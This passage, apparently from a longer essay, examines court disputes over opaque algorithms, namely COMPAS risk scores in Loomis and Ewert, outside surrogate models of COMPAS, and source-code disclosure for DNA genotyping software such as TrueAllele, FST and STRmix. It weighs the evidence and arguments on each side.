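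Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding had been a significant problem, because neither side's lawyer could say much about how COMPAS works. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. A judge who has only the five warnings would find that difficult, because they give reasons to discount a score but don't indicate by how much.

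The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review *Loomis* in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled for a man whose sentencing judge had refused to show him his completed risk assessment, but Loomis had been given access to his. The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide the due process question in *State v. Gordon* (2018) because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. A search for rulings up to 2026 found none overruling *Loomis*.

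### Ewert v. Canada: who must show that a tool works

The Wisconsin court required a warning about the lack of a local validation study. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), holding that the prison service had broken the law because similar research was lacking.

Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada had used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Results from some of them influenced his security classification, his requests for temporary absence and whether the service would recommend parole. The tools' developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. An expert for Ewert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous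 prisoners, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound.

The federal appeals court rejected the claim because Ewert had not proved that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed by seven votes to two. A statute required the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders was as accurate as possible, so Ewert only had to show that the service had not taken those steps. It had known about the concern since 2000, and had investigated other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five. To keep using them, it had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenters thought that the statute only required accurate records of the scores.

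*Ewert* differs from *Loomis* more because of that statute than because of a different view of risk scores. All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, partly because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk Indigenous prisoners posed. A legislature can require the user of a tool to test it, as Canada's did. But the required research would examine whether the scores are accurate for a group, and would not explain why Ewert received his scores.

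### Imitating COMPAS from outside

The first widely read attempt to find out what drives the scores came from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. As it describes in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, it used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and matched them with court and jail records. For 6,172 defendants scored before trial, it fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the odds that COMPAS would rate someone medium or high instead of low. Leaving out the terms for other racial groups, the result was

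log-odds = −1.526 + 0.477 · (black) + 1.308 · (under 25) − 1.356 · (over 45) + 0.269 · (number of priors) + 0.221 · (female) − 0.311 · (misdemeanour) + 0.686 · (reoffended within two years).

ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That figure is correct only for the formula's baseline case: a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no new offence in the next two years. The formula gives him a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is black. The gap in relative terms shrinks as the number of priors grows:

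| Priors | White | Black | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 25.9% | 45% |
| 5 | 45.5% | 57.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 76.2% | 83.8% | 10% |

The regression is also an odd imitation of COMPAS, because one of its inputs is whether the person later reoffended, which was not yet known when COMPAS produced the score. ProPublica explained in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it wanted to find out whether race was related to high scores after adjusting for other factors. That is a reasonable test for a disparity, but it does not show how COMPAS calculates a score. Northpointe objected that the regressions were misspecified, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still calls the finding of racial bias false.

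ProPublica reached its other main finding without a surrogate, by comparing scores directly with outcomes. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year data, which contain too many reoffenders. Many later studies used the same data.

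In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted two readable models to ProPublica's data, one as a surrogate for the COMPAS score and the other to predict who actually reoffended. Both were additive, meaning that each input has its own curve and the contributions add up, so one can subtract one model's curve for age, say, from the other's to see where COMPAS seems to depart from actual reoffending. The same method, applied to a scoring rule for police stops with known weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three inputs, recovered exactly those weights and gave every other input zero.

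It did much worse on COMPAS, with a typical error of 2.01 points on the ten-point scale, enough to move a defendant from a 6 (medium) to a 4 (low) or an 8 (high). A random forest, a far more flexible model, did no better at 2.02. Adding about 3,000 more people reduced the error only to 1.98, so too little data was probably not the main reason. Tan and colleagues suspected that inputs were missing and devised a test. If the data lack something that both influences the score and helps predict reoffending, the two models should tend to make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other scoring systems.

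*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) trained a large set of decision trees to predict whether COMPAS rated someone low risk, then used SHAP to explain the trees' predictions. The resulting attributions describe the trees, not COMPAS itself.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) is often cited for reducing COMPAS to two inputs. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the inputs were age and number of past convictions, and the two-input model predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each. The participants' accuracy averaged 62 percent, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

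Dressel and Farid's two-input model predicts reoffending, not the COMPAS score, so it is not a surrogate for COMPAS. Two models that are each right about 65 percent of people could disagree about as many as 70 percent of them, if they were never wrong about the same person. The result is evidence that COMPAS may be unnecessary, but it doesn't show how COMPAS works.

### Where the outside models disagree

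Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that missing inputs distorted all the earlier surrogates, as they may have distorted Baldus's regression. For example, if young defendants tend to give answers about drugs and work that indicate higher risk, and the data lack those answers, the surrogate will exaggerate the role of age.

They tried to isolate the effect of age instead. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score, before its conversion to a 1-to-10 scale, as a weighted sum that falls by the same amount with each year of age. People with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age, so on a graph of scores against age they should form a straight lower edge. The actual edge was bent. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033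 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it fell by 0.205 a year up to about 22, and much more slowly afterwards.

Rudin's curve contradicts both earlier surrogates. ProPublica had sorted people into three age groups and treated everyone within a group alike, which is a poor approximation where the curve is steep. Tan and colleagues had found that COMPAS rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, but on Rudin's curve, age adds the most to the scores of the youngest defendants. Only 3 percent of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so Tan's finding rests on few cases. Rudin's curve also has a weakness, because the team fitted the general-score version to just 100 people and had to assume that their unseen answers were the least risky ones.

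The argument about race depends on the age curve. COMPAS does not ask for race, so the issue is whether other answers act as proxies for it. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age effect from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of their best model from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica had been wrong.

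The figures do not support so firm a rebuttal. If COMPAS in effect added 0.25 points to the raw score of every black defendant, about half of the people in the data, regardless of their other answers, the result would be an improvement of about this size. A young defendant's score takes more than four years of age to change by that much. A small gain in average accuracy can therefore hide an effect that matters to a defendant. The gain might also reflect missing answers about work or education that correlate with race. Rudin's team had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items used in the general score, and none of the 22 about work, education and drug use.

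Tan and colleagues built one model to imitate COMPAS and another to predict actual reoffending. The COMPAS imitation assigned black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the reoffending model did. This difference could exist even if race added little to a prediction of COMPAS scores. Tan and colleagues also cautioned that the records of reoffending may reflect discrimination.

Better statistics might narrow these disagreements but could not show how COMPAS scored one defendant. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, which found that among models that all approximate COMPAS well, some depend on race much more than others. A defendant could choose one of these models and the state another, and a court could decide between them only if COMPAS itself were run on the defendant's answers. Rudin's team acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could check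 the team's hypotheses.

### Glenn Rodríguez and the wrong answer

A parole board denied release to Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, after COMPAS had calculated his score using an incorrect answer on his form. He noticed the mistake only after the denial. In an earlier version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) write that he could not get the decision changed because he could not demonstrate that the mistake had affected his score. Being able to check his answers therefore did not give him the protection that the Wisconsin court had assumed it would give defendants.

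An outside surrogate would have helped Rodríguez little, since a typical error of two points could easily exceed the effect of one answer. He needed someone to enter the correct answer and run COMPAS again. Northpointe could have reported the second score without revealing any weights.

Rodríguez knew which answer was wrong, but Rudin and colleagues could not confirm the errors they suspected in the Broward data. They found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible violence score, including a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges. Someone may have entered the wrong data or left some out, but without the formula the researchers could not rule out a legitimate reason for the low score.

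### Using a readable model instead

Rudin prefers readable models to explained ones in the courts too. Rudin and colleagues cite studies, some of them on the Broward data, in which models based on age and counts of past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones did. A judge could memorise some of these models and work out a score without a calculator. If Rodríguez's score had come from such a model, he could have recalculated it himself.

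The COMPAS data also weaken the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a plain linear model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 to 75 percent for their readable additive models and 73 percent for a random forest. On police stops, the forest scored slightly higher, at 87 percent against 84 to 85, but the difference was within the margins of error. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. None of these models is highly accurate, however. By ProPublica's count, COMPAS was correct for about 65 percent of defendants, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55 percent.

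Another objection is that people will contest readable models too. Rudin and colleagues themselves point out that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They also describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, transparent scoring system. The system understated his risk, and after his release he killed a bystander. With a readable model, such errors can still happen and people can still disagree about whether a court should hold a defendant's youth against him, but the parties can argue about both directly, without first having to guess at the formula. For instance, the earlier version of Rudin's article wrongly stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. This could be corrected in the published version because ProPublica had printed its whole regression.

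Companies may also have less reason to develop tools that anyone can copy. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics will build good models at no cost to the justice system. That may be true, but someone would still have to pay to maintain the models. The Wisconsin court required a warning that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.

COMPAS may not need to be replaced with a simpler model. Tan and colleagues' linear imitation matched it almost as closely as their more complex ones did, which suggested to them that the formula might be very simple. Rudin and colleagues likewise regard COMPAS as a product of sociological research rather than modern machine learning. If they are right, the obstacle in *Loomis* was a claim of trade secrecy, like those that makers of DNA software have raised, and an expert who could inspect the weights under a protective order would not have needed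 a surrogate.

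## DNA analysis software: State v. Pickett and the source code

Unlike the risk scores in *Loomis*, DNA results presented to a jury must satisfy the rules of evidence, so a judge first has to decide whether the software that produced them is reliable. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division held that a man accused of murder was entitled to the source code so that he could challenge the software's reliability. New York's highest court and two federal appeals courts have accepted tests of the software as sufficient evidence that it is reliable.

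These disputes are all about the original program, and nobody offered the courts a surrogate model of it. They are still closely comparable to a dispute over a surrogate, because one side in each case asked the court to accept published papers, test results or the inventor's testimony in place of the program itself.

### What a DNA program calculates

A forensic laboratory copies short stretches of DNA at a set number of places, called loci, and measures their lengths. Everyone has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, which appear as peaks on a graph. A sample from one person has at most two real peaks per locus, so an analyst can compare it directly with a suspect's profile. In a mixture, the peaks of several people overlap. If there is very little DNA, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out) or a stray one may appear from contamination (drop-in). Copying also adds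 small false peaks next to the real ones.

Probabilistic genotyping software tries to untangle such mixtures. The analyst enters the data and an assumption about how many people contributed. The program then tries out a very large number of possible combinations of profiles and gives more probability to those that fit the peaks better. Finally it compares the result with the suspect's profile and reports a likelihood ratio:

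LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one locus the victim has alleles 12 and 14, the suspect has 16 and 17, and the graph shows all four. This is what one would expect if the suspect is the other contributor, so the top of the fraction is 1. If 10 percent of the alleles in the population are 16s and 20 percent are 17s, then 2 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 4 percent, of people have that pair, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.04 and the ratio is 25. Ratios from independent loci multiply, so ten loci like this one would give 25¹⁰, about 95 trillion.

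A ratio of 25 means that the data are 25 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not. That doesn't make him 25 times as likely to have contributed as not. If 1,000 other men could equally well have left the DNA, the probability that it was his is only 25 in 1,025, or 2.4 percent. The New Jersey opinion blurs this distinction by describing the ratio as a comparison between the probabilities that two people contributed.

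Now suppose the 17 is missing from the graph. The software has to allow for drop-out, so it needs some probability d that an allele fails to appear. If 12s and 14s each make up 20 percent of alleles and the victim's own alleles always show, the ratio for this locus becomes

LR = d(1 − d) / [ 0.01(1 − d²) + 0.08(1 − d) + 0.10 · d(1 − d) ]

The three terms at the bottom cover the other people who could have produced the same graph: those with two 16s, those with a 16 and an allele hidden behind the victim's, and those with a 16 and some other allele that dropped out. On the same evidence, the ratio is 3.4 when d = 0.5, which favours the prosecution, and 0.22 when d = 0.02, which favours the defence by about 4.6 to 1. Real programs estimate drop-out from peak heights and much else, but somebody still has to choose the method and code it correctly.

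### What Pickett asked for and what the company offered

In April 2017, two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and found two guns and a ski mask along the route. The state laboratory could not interpret the DNA from the guns by traditional methods. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to one gun and the mask. It did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

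New Jersey's criminal courts still applied the *Frye* test of general acceptance at the time. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and invented TrueAllele, testified for two days at the hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, the outside libraries it used, the development documents, the logs of bugs and changes, and the records behind the validation studies, including any unexpected results. The defence's expert, the systems engineer Nathan Adams, had already reviewed the code of two similar programs.

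Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect the code on the company's computer, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to give them to the company afterwards. Any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The company later dropped its demand for the notes but kept the penalty and the handwriting rule. The state also wanted the defence to take out $3 million in liability insurance.

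Adams objected that he needed to run the code as well as read it, and to consult specialists in biology and statistics. Perlin unintentionally supported this objection by saying that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, which would take someone eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The appeals judges took this as proof that reading the code on a screen would not be a meaningful review.

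The trial judge refused the defence's request, and the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. A defendant who wants the source code of novel DNA software must show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the other side to try to produce it, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
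3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for instance with a protective order;
4. anything else that is particular to the case.

Pickett satisfied all four. The judges relied heavily on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which treated whether a method is scientifically valid and whether the software carries it out correctly as separate questions. Thirty-six validation studies of TrueAllele addressed the first question. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and an adviser on the seventh. Eighteen courts had refused to order a review of the code, but none had examined whether it did what Perlin said. They had relied on his testimony, his studies and one another, and the judges called the result a "house of cards".

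Upturn (2020), a group that works on fairness in technology, pointed out another weakness. The version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the state cited, and changes to the code can introduce new errors.

According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors soon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling relied on incorrect information. But the decision remained good law in New Jersey. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered disclosure of the same code a few weeks after the New Jersey ruling.

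The company has since loosened its terms somewhat. Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Software by Legal Teams* (2023) allows an expert to type notes on a computer the company provides, and offers lawyers and experts three months of access to the working program. The policy does not mention an automatic fine. But the expert must sign a confidentiality agreement a month in advance, pay the full costs and work under constant supervision. The company also keeps the right to refuse.

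### FST and STRmix: errors found by reading and by testing

The best evidence for reading the code comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted releasing the code until a federal judge ordered it to. Adams examined the code and found errors, and also found that the program did not use the method described in its validation studies.

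FST contained an undocumented function that removed data from the calculation, without notifying the user, when the frequencies of the alleles seen at a locus added up to more than 0.97. Someone may have added the function after a validation study, in which case the study tested a version of FST without it.

Leaving out a locus is the same as setting its likelihood ratio to 1. Leaving out one whose ratio would have been 0.22, as in the drop-out example, multiplies the overall figure by 4.6, while leaving out one whose ratio would have been 25 divides it by 25. So the function could help some defendants and harm others. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two software experts who filed a brief in *Pickett*, said that it tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the judges agreed. A lawyer would have had to know the function existed to raise the matter at trial.

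The medical examiner's office stopped using FST. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) recounts that in *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted such a program's output without a full hearing on general acceptance. In *State v. Rochat* (2022), a New Jersey appeals court found that the state had not shown FST to be generally accepted, according to a summary by Midpage.

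The New Jersey judges were less careful about a second example, STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. Early in the *Pickett* opinion they wrote that analysts had discovered errors after the developers had to reveal their code. Much later they conceded that testing had found the errors first. STRmix (2021) objected that code review had not uncovered any of its coding errors. Adams disagreed in part, testifying that in 2015 he had found potential problems in the code that he could not have learned about any other way.

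The effect of STRmix's errors is also in dispute. Heimdahl and Matthews said that one error affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios. A newspaper report cited in *Pickett* said that the ratios in the old and new statements appeared to be the same. In a later New Jersey case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office accused Heimdahl of misusing a newspaper article to suggest that code review had revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, discussed 15 known coding errors in his testimony in that case and said he had no evidence that any had produced a large false match.

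FST shows that reading the source code can reveal problems that validation studies miss. STRmix mostly supports the vendors' argument that testing can find errors too.

### The courts that accepted testing

In *People v Wakefield*, a year after *Pickett*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) upheld the use of TrueAllele in a New York trial for the murder of a man strangled with a guitar amplifier cord. The police laboratory ignored peaks below a set height, which left it with 4 of 15 loci for the back of the victim's shirt collar. From these it calculated a probability of 1 in 1,088 for an unrelated person. TrueAllele also used the low peaks and reported a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the collar. It reported 5.88 billion for the cord, for which the laboratory could not calculate a statistic.

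John Wakefield's lawyers wanted the source code for both the *Frye* hearing and the trial. The majority held that he did not need the code to contest general acceptance. By then, TrueAllele had been through about 25 validation studies, four of them independent of Perlin. Two of those four came from the state police laboratory that was preparing to use the program. A state commission had approved it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had used it on its own reference materials.

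Several facts limit *Wakefield*'s weight as a precedent against disclosure. The prosecution did not possess the code, New York's discovery statute at the time did not cover it, and Wakefield's lawyers never filed a motion showing a particular need for it. They called no expert at the hearing. Their expert at trial agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, but suggested that it had got there indirectly. The majority treated whether the code worked as intended as separate from general acceptance, so it did not answer the question that had decided *Pickett*.

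The lawyers also argued that the source code was the real witness and that Perlin was testifying only as a "surrogate". They meant a person who speaks for an absent witness, not a surrogate model. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The majority replied that nobody can cross-examine source code, and that Wakefield had been able to cross-examine Perlin, who wrote it.

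Judge Jenny Rivera would have excluded the evidence, though she voted to uphold the conviction because the rest of the case was overwhelming. She objected that the studies in evidence all involved Perlin and that nobody outside the company had seen the code. She also noted his testimony that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions and that his team had made no effort to keep the old ones. A defendant who appeals years later may therefore be unable to rerun the version that implicated him. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) points out that her opinion could allow defendants in future cases to get the code under a protective order.

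Federal courts apply Rule 702 and *Daubert* instead of *Frye*. Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote the Sixth Circuit's 2021 opinion in *United States v. Gissantaner*. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate, and STRmix linked Gissantaner to the gun. The Federal Judicial Center notes that his DNA could account for only 7 percent of the mixture. PCAST had found adequate published evidence only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent.

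The trial judge in *United States v. Gissantaner* appointed two experts. According to Justia, both considered STRmix reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable for this sample. The judge excluded the result. The Sixth Circuit reversed because the program was testable, peer-reviewed studies had examined it, its errors had been measured, and forensic laboratories widely accepted it.

In March 2026 the Third Circuit largely followed this reasoning for TrueAllele. Judge Emil Bove (2026) wrote the opinion in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Anderson had argued that he needed the source code to test the software himself. According to the National Law Review, the court answered that existing independent testing was sufficient. Perlin's own account, in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, adds that the defence had access to the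 working program and chose not to run any tests. The judges refused to allow a "fishing expedition" through the code. They also defined the relevant scientists as forensic geneticists, whereas the New Jersey judges had included computer scientists, who expect someone to examine the code.

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted the vendor's TrueAllele program more than fifty times and that all nine appeals over its reliability were decided in its favor. Jurors are not bound by these rulings. Cybergenetics' *New York v Edward Holley* describes a case in which a judge admitted the program's results without a hearing. The first jury could not agree, and the second acquitted the defendant in March 2026.

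### How far testing can go

The New Jersey judges had an argument that testing could never be enough. One can check a breathalyser against a blood sample, they reasoned, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. This is right about a single ratio but not about many of them. If a program's probabilities are correct, the average ratio for people who did not contribute must be 1:

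Σ P(data | other) · [ P(data | suspect) / P(data | other) ] = Σ P(data | suspect) = 1

If the program works correctly, no more than one non-contributor in a thousand should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, and no more than one in a million should get a ratio of a million or higher. A laboratory can test this by preparing mixtures from known people, comparing them with the profiles of people who are not in them, and counting the high ratios. The Monmouth County prosecutors cited a study in which 31 laboratories made more than 28 million such comparisons using 2,825 mixtures. If ratios of a million or higher came up far more than 28 times in those comparisons, something would be wrong with the program.

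This sort of test can't verify figures as extreme as those that juries hear. For Anderson, TrueAllele reported a ratio of 11.5 trillion, and Cybergenetics put the error rate at one in 146 trillion people. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so an error rate like that has to come from a calculation that assumes the model is correct, not from counting mistakes.

A good average also cannot rule out a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Heimdahl and Matthews stressed that correct results on the tested samples do not guarantee correct results on samples unlike them. FST's rule about frequencies above 0.97 is an example. A tester who knew about the rule could have designed samples on either side of that limit, but without that knowledge might never have noticed it. Reading the code and testing it work best together, and a court that accepts one as a complete substitute for the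 other puts somebody's liberty at risk.

### When two programs disagree

A defendant who cannot get the code might run a second program on the same data. William Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, analysed a federal case in which this happened. Both results favoured the defendant, but they differed by a factor of at least 50,000. With STRmix, the data were 24 times as probable if he had not contributed. With TrueAllele, the figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population. Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in thresholds, modelling assumptions and estimates of each contributor's share, and to a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci.

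In an earlier New York murder case, against Oral Nicholas Hillary, TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix's result implicated him. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the laboratory that had produced the data had not validated the program, and Hillary was later acquitted.

Perlin used the same technique in TrueAllele's favour. He reports that Cybergenetics ran five publicly available programs on the data from Anderson's gun:

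| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

All six linked Anderson to the gun, but the highest figure is about ten billion times the lowest. Some of these programs use only which peaks are present, while others also use their heights, and a method that uses more information can justifiably reach a larger ratio. The high figures are therefore not necessarily inflated. The table gives little support to the specific figure of 11.5 trillion, but it does support the weaker claim that several reasonable methods connect Anderson with the mixture.

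Agreement between programs makes it less likely that a bug in one of them created the match, but it doesn't protect against errors they share. They all start from the same laboratory data, so contamination would affect all their results, and they may all use the same assumed number of contributors. Disagreement can show a jury how much the result depends on programmers' choices, but not which program is right. Only tests on known mixtures similar to the disputed one can help determine that.

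A second program also cannot show how the first one reached its answer. It is not a surrogate model, because nobody fitted it to imitate the first, and two programs can reach similar ratios from different loci. Thompson could locate the differences only because he had results for each locus from both programs.

### The argument over trade secrets

A trade-secret privilege lets the owner withhold the material entirely unless the other side overcomes the privilege. Rebecca Wexler (2018), in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argues that criminal courts should not recognise the privilege and instead use protective orders.

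Businesses that sue each other routinely exchange source code under protective orders, even though their opponents are often competitors who could gain from misusing it. A defendant's expert usually has no such interest, so Wexler sees no good reason to give an accused person less access than a rival company would get. She also warns that a trade secret privilege encourages companies to claim secrecy too broadly, because the people best placed to dispute the claim cannot see the material.

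Perlin's declaration in *Pickett* contains the vendors' main arguments. At least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a competitor could profit from seeing TrueAllele's code. Disclosure is hard to undo, and a company whose product appears in many trials would have to trust many experts to keep its code secret. He also considered the code irrelevant, because the company had published its method and anyone could test the program.

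The worry about leaks is a reason to impose a strict protective order rather than withhold the code. The New Jersey judges noted that a Northern California model order for patent cases, where the commercial stakes can be immense, contains no automatic financial penalty. It also lets experts print parts of the code. Pickett's proposal would have excluded anyone with an interest in competing software and punished wilful breaches. The state's lawyer conceded on appeal that disclosure would not harm the prosecution.

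If the code is irrelevant, as claimed, a judge can refuse the request for that reason, without any privilege to keep it secret. Perlin also asked why Anderson's experts had not begun with the available source code of the other programs in the table. That is a fair question, but the availability of that code also shows that people will develop DNA software without keeping the code secret. It is less certain that they would invest as much in it.

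*Pickett* does not go as far as Wexler. New Jersey has a statutory privilege for trade secrets, which does not apply when it would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and the defendant still has to show a need for the material. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would go further in federal cases. It would stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from defendants and require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for testing forensic software. Representative Mark Takano introduced the bill in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none of those versions became law. In the EU, a court or regulator may examine the trade secret and decide how much the individual should learn.

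### What defence lawyers can do with access

A right to inspect source code is of little use to a defence lawyer who cannot find an expert to examine it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States about DNA programs, facial recognition and gunshot detectors. Interviewees had trouble finding out how vendors had built the software and how the police had used it. They also reported that judges and jurors tended to accept its results uncritically, and that experts who could examine it were hard to find. The sample is too small to establish how common these problems are, but a disclosure order alone would not remove them.

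The murder case against Paul Caneiro in New Jersey illustrates the last of them. By then the state's supreme court had replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test similar to *Daubert*. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Marc Lemieux (2025) heard twelve days of testimony and argument before admitting results from STRmix. Computer scientists for the defence insisted that a full review of the software was essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had stopped after finding the supporting documents inadequate, and Lemieux held this against them.

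The amount of work may partly explain this. According to the prosecutors' brief, the state police laboratory's own validation took two to three years and thousands of hours. Keith Inman, a defence expert, had not finished assessing the data from that laboratory and estimated that he would need another six to eight months for the other laboratory in the case. The prosecutors took the volume of data as a sign of thorough testing, but it is also a reason why few defendants will ever be able to check the data.

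*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), by Rediet Abebe and colleagues including Jin and Wexler, proposes a cheaper and more focused approach in which the defence would choose test conditions that resemble its own case and measure how the software performs under them. In Gissantaner's case, for example, the defence might have asked for mixtures in which the person of interest supplied about 7 percent of the DNA. Good results on mixtures with equal shares would be weak evidence of the software's accuracy in that case. A refused applicant has the same reason to ask how faithful a surrogate is on refusals.

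Such tests require the working program, suitable samples and funding, but not source code. The defence must also be able to publish or present what it finds. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that the legal system would have to change before most defendants could use their method.

Sometimes the defence does not know which software the police used. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives investigating an armed robbery sent a surveillance image to the New York police, whose facial recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of photo arrays. The prosecution did not plan to use the search as evidence, and the trial judge refused to order disclosure. The Appellate Division reversed, relying in part on *Pickett*, and held that Arteaga was entitled to information about the software and its error rates, the image the analyst used and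 how the search was carried out.

*Arteaga* extends disclosure to software that only supplied a lead. If the search pointed the police to the wrong man, the witnesses may have chosen him because his photograph was in front of them. A surrogate that explained why the software rated Arteaga's face as similar would not address that possibility. His lawyers needed to know how many other candidates the search had returned, whether the analyst had edited the image, and how often the software made mistakes with images of that quality.

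### Offering a surrogate in place of the program

If the maker of a DNA program refused to disclose its code but offered a surrogate showing how each peak contributed to the likelihood ratio, that should not be enough under *Pickett*. The New Jersey judges would not accept published descriptions of TrueAllele in place of its code, because they wanted to know whether the code followed the descriptions. A surrogate has the advantage over such papers of being fitted to what the program actually does. But it only reflects the program's behaviour on the samples used to fit it, and it could have high fidelity overall while missing a rarely triggered rule like the one in FST.

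*Wakefield*, *Gissantaner* and *Anderson* did not require anyone to read the code, but the studies in those cases tested the original program on DNA from known people. A vendor who relied on these cases would still need such studies, however high the surrogate's fidelity, and would also have to show that the surrogate was accurate for mixtures like the one in dispute. The court in *Anderson* also counted against the defence the fact that it could have run its own tests but had not. That reasoning does not help a vendor who supplies a surrogate but will not let the defence run the program.

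An expert with access to the program may not need the surrogate. Three months of access from Cybergenetics would give the expert enough time to change the assumed number of contributors, remove a doubtful peak or lower its height, and see the effect on the reported ratio.

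## Scores that could not be checked: Houston's teachers

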